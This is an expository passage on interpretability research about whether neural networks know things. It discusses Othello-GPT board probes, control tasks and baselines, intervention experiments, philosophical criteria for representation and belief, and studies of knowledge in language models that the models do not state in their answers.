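A probe can read the board accurately from a network's activations even if the network never computed the board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute it from any activations that preserve the list of moves. Even a network with random weights may preserve the list. Its activations would then have as much mutual information with the board as the trained network's, so if knowledge were just mutual information, training would have added no knowledge of the board.

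One safeguard is a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers train the same probe to predict arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word in a text. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these categories, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them itself. A probe is more trustworthy if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task.

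Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, instead compares a probe with what one could predict from simple features of the input. For Othello, these features include who placed each disc but not which discs have since changed colour. A program with only this information is right about 80% of squares, which Garg calls the floor. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. Garg then calculates what share of the gap a probe covers:

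(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The linear probe for colour classifies 74% of squares correctly, so it scores (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.3, which is worse than a program that ignores every change of colour. With the labels "mine" and "yours" instead, a linear probe scores 0.92. This is good evidence that the network keeps track of the discs that change colour.

Other well-known probes do less well on this test. Some researchers have predicted a chatbot user's age, gender or education from a language model's activations with 94–98% accuracy. Garg found that a program using only short sequences of words from the conversation was about as accurate. The conversations contained deliberate clues, so the result doesn't settle whether the model represents its users.

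### Does the network use the board?

A network can also contain information that doesn't affect what it does. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations partway through the network's calculation until the probe showed a different disc on one square, without changing the list of moves. If the network relies on its represented board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

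They counted the legal moves that the network missed and the illegal ones that it included as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network can't have been recalling similar positions from training. Nanda and colleagues got comparable results more simply, by adding their probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

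*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes from the probes and interventions that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game. That is reasonable if understanding requires only an accurate internal model that guides the network's predictions. But the network doesn't seem to rely on its internal board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board becomes correct. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the represented board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network probably combines several methods.

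OthelloGPT doesn't seem to hold a second copy of the board that a linear probe could read. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the directions that a probe had used in one layer and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three answers.

### What would make it a belief?

In *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use it in the right way to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Othello-GPT's internal board seems to meet all three. When Li and colleagues altered it, the network misrepresented the real board and predicted moves that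 were illegal on that board.

For Harding, "use" requires an effect on the output that helps with a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the account less general. It also rejects the condition about misrepresentation, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success, as with the animal that runs from every rustle.

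A network's internal state may contain evidence of the task it learned. Li and colleagues studied networks that predict Othello moves, measuring how much each predicted move depended on each disc the network represented. In the network trained on random games, the important discs were almost always those that made the move legal. In another network, trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player could guess what the first network had learned to do from its pattern of important discs. The player would need to know Othello but wouldn't need to see the training records.

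Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a higher standard for beliefs in large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. They look for a general representation of truth, and list four requirements that a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The representation is mostly right about things we would expect the model to get right.
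- **Coherence.** It treats "A and B" the same as "B and A", and doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe that classified simple factual statements as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probe had evidently detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original examples.

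Garg provides better, more recent evidence from a re-examination of probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probes were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a program trained on the wording alone did no better than chance. The probes had therefore detected something that works for two very different subjects, but it might not be truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can test probes only on settled questions, where what is true is usually also what most people believe.

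Testing whether a network uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If a network represents "people" as plural, it should predict "are" as the next word, and changing the representation to singular should make it predict "is". With a belief, the right effect depends on what the system is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises somebody who doesn't want to get wet to take an umbrella. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends a newspaper instead, we have evidence that it was using the belief. We can observe this change without knowing anybody's goal, but we can call the new advice worse only because the person wants to stay dry.

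Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track the truth in a different way for every subject and still have beliefs in some sense. They require uniformity mainly because people could hardly find or use such a patchwork. The requirement therefore concerns whether people could understand a description of the model's beliefs, rather than whether the model has any.

### A model's views on the platypus

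In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) give an example where the definition of knowledge determines whether a language model knows a fact. They asked Llama 3 whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals.

If knowledge is true belief, and a belief has to be consistent with the model's other beliefs and the model must also believe everything that follows from it, then the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. If knowledge requires only a true belief and a justification, the model does know this, because it gave a correct explanation when asked for one. It also knows this if knowledge is belief that generally helps make correct and relevant predictions, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right.

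Of the five definitions that Fierro and colleagues consider, only the one about predictions requires knowledge to be useful, and they say a target task could determine which predictions are relevant. Another, based on intellectual virtue, requires a belief to come only from a concern for truth. That concern is an aim, but the belief needn't be useful for anything else.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. The virtue definition was popular with both groups, but 60% of the philosophers disagreed with the definition about predictions, which is the closest to Flint's. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their question may have put people off by implying that all knowledge has to serve some user's goal. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer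 scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes.

### Facts that a model doesn't state

The platypus test relied on the model's answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, wanted to know whether models contain facts that don't show up in their answers, so they needed a definition that applies to both. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, give each answer a score, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. Knowledge is then

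K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher K, on average, than every external score.

Gekhman and colleagues tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used about 1,700 questions about who a person's spouse is, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label a musician is on. Each model generated 1,000 answers to each question, another language model marked them, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. They computed the internal score with a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions.

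One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Gemma was more likely to generate the correct answer than the incorrect one in three pairs. When the researchers asked Gemma whether each answer was true, it was more likely to say "True" for the correct answer in five pairs. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

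On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model hadn't given a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

These results are good evidence that a model contains more information than its usual answers show. It is less certain that the extra information is *hidden*, because the definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and the researchers tried only three. Of those three, asking the model to check each answer worked best, which largely explains why the gap for Llama was so small. A better way of asking might reduce the gap further.

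Whether the information is *knowledge* depends on the definition. Gekhman and colleagues don't require the model to use the information. Harding, and Herrmann and Levinstein, would also require that changing the activations the probe reads changes the model's behaviour appropriately. The stricter definition of true belief in the platypus example would also require checking related facts, which Gekhman and colleagues leave to future work.

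Flint would require the information to be ready for action, so the answer depends on what we count as the system. The models' standard answers had an average accuracy of 21.2%, which rose to 23.7% when the researchers let the probe choose among each model's 1,000 answers. The model and probe together can act on information that the model alone didn't put into its answers. But adding a probe is rather like adding a program that interprets the images on Flint's data recorder.

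The method also depends partly on what the model says. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, so they could be fairly sure it had the relevant information.

### One state, two boards

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one experiment, both versions had the same rules, but the second used scrambled names for the squares. The directions representing the two boards at first seemed unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The network had represented both boards with the same structure, but in different codes.

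In other experiments, where the two games had different rules, probes trained on one game could change the represented board in the second nearly as well as probes trained on the second game, so the network seems to use much the same representation for both. Compared with the original Othello result, this is stronger evidence that a network's representation can be independent of the exact form of its input.

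But some lists of moves are legal in two games and lead to different boards. In one variant, for example, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The network receives only the moves, so its activations are the same whichever game the moves come from. Chawla and colleagues found that when two games differ sharply, the network commits to one of them early instead of keeping track of both. Suppose it commits to ordinary Othello while the moves still fit either game. It then represents the board correctly if the moves come from ordinary Othello and incorrectly if they come from the variant, although every weight and activation is the same.

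Since knowledge must be true, we can't tell from a network's internal state alone whether it knows the position on the board. We also have to look at the board, which Flint's approach allows. To examine his robot vacuum cleaner, a researcher could train probes on examples of human behaviour that she had labelled herself, then alter the representations they found and watch what the machine did. She wouldn't have to ask the machine anything, but she would have to decide which facts to look for and specify a goal before she could say that the machine was using them well.
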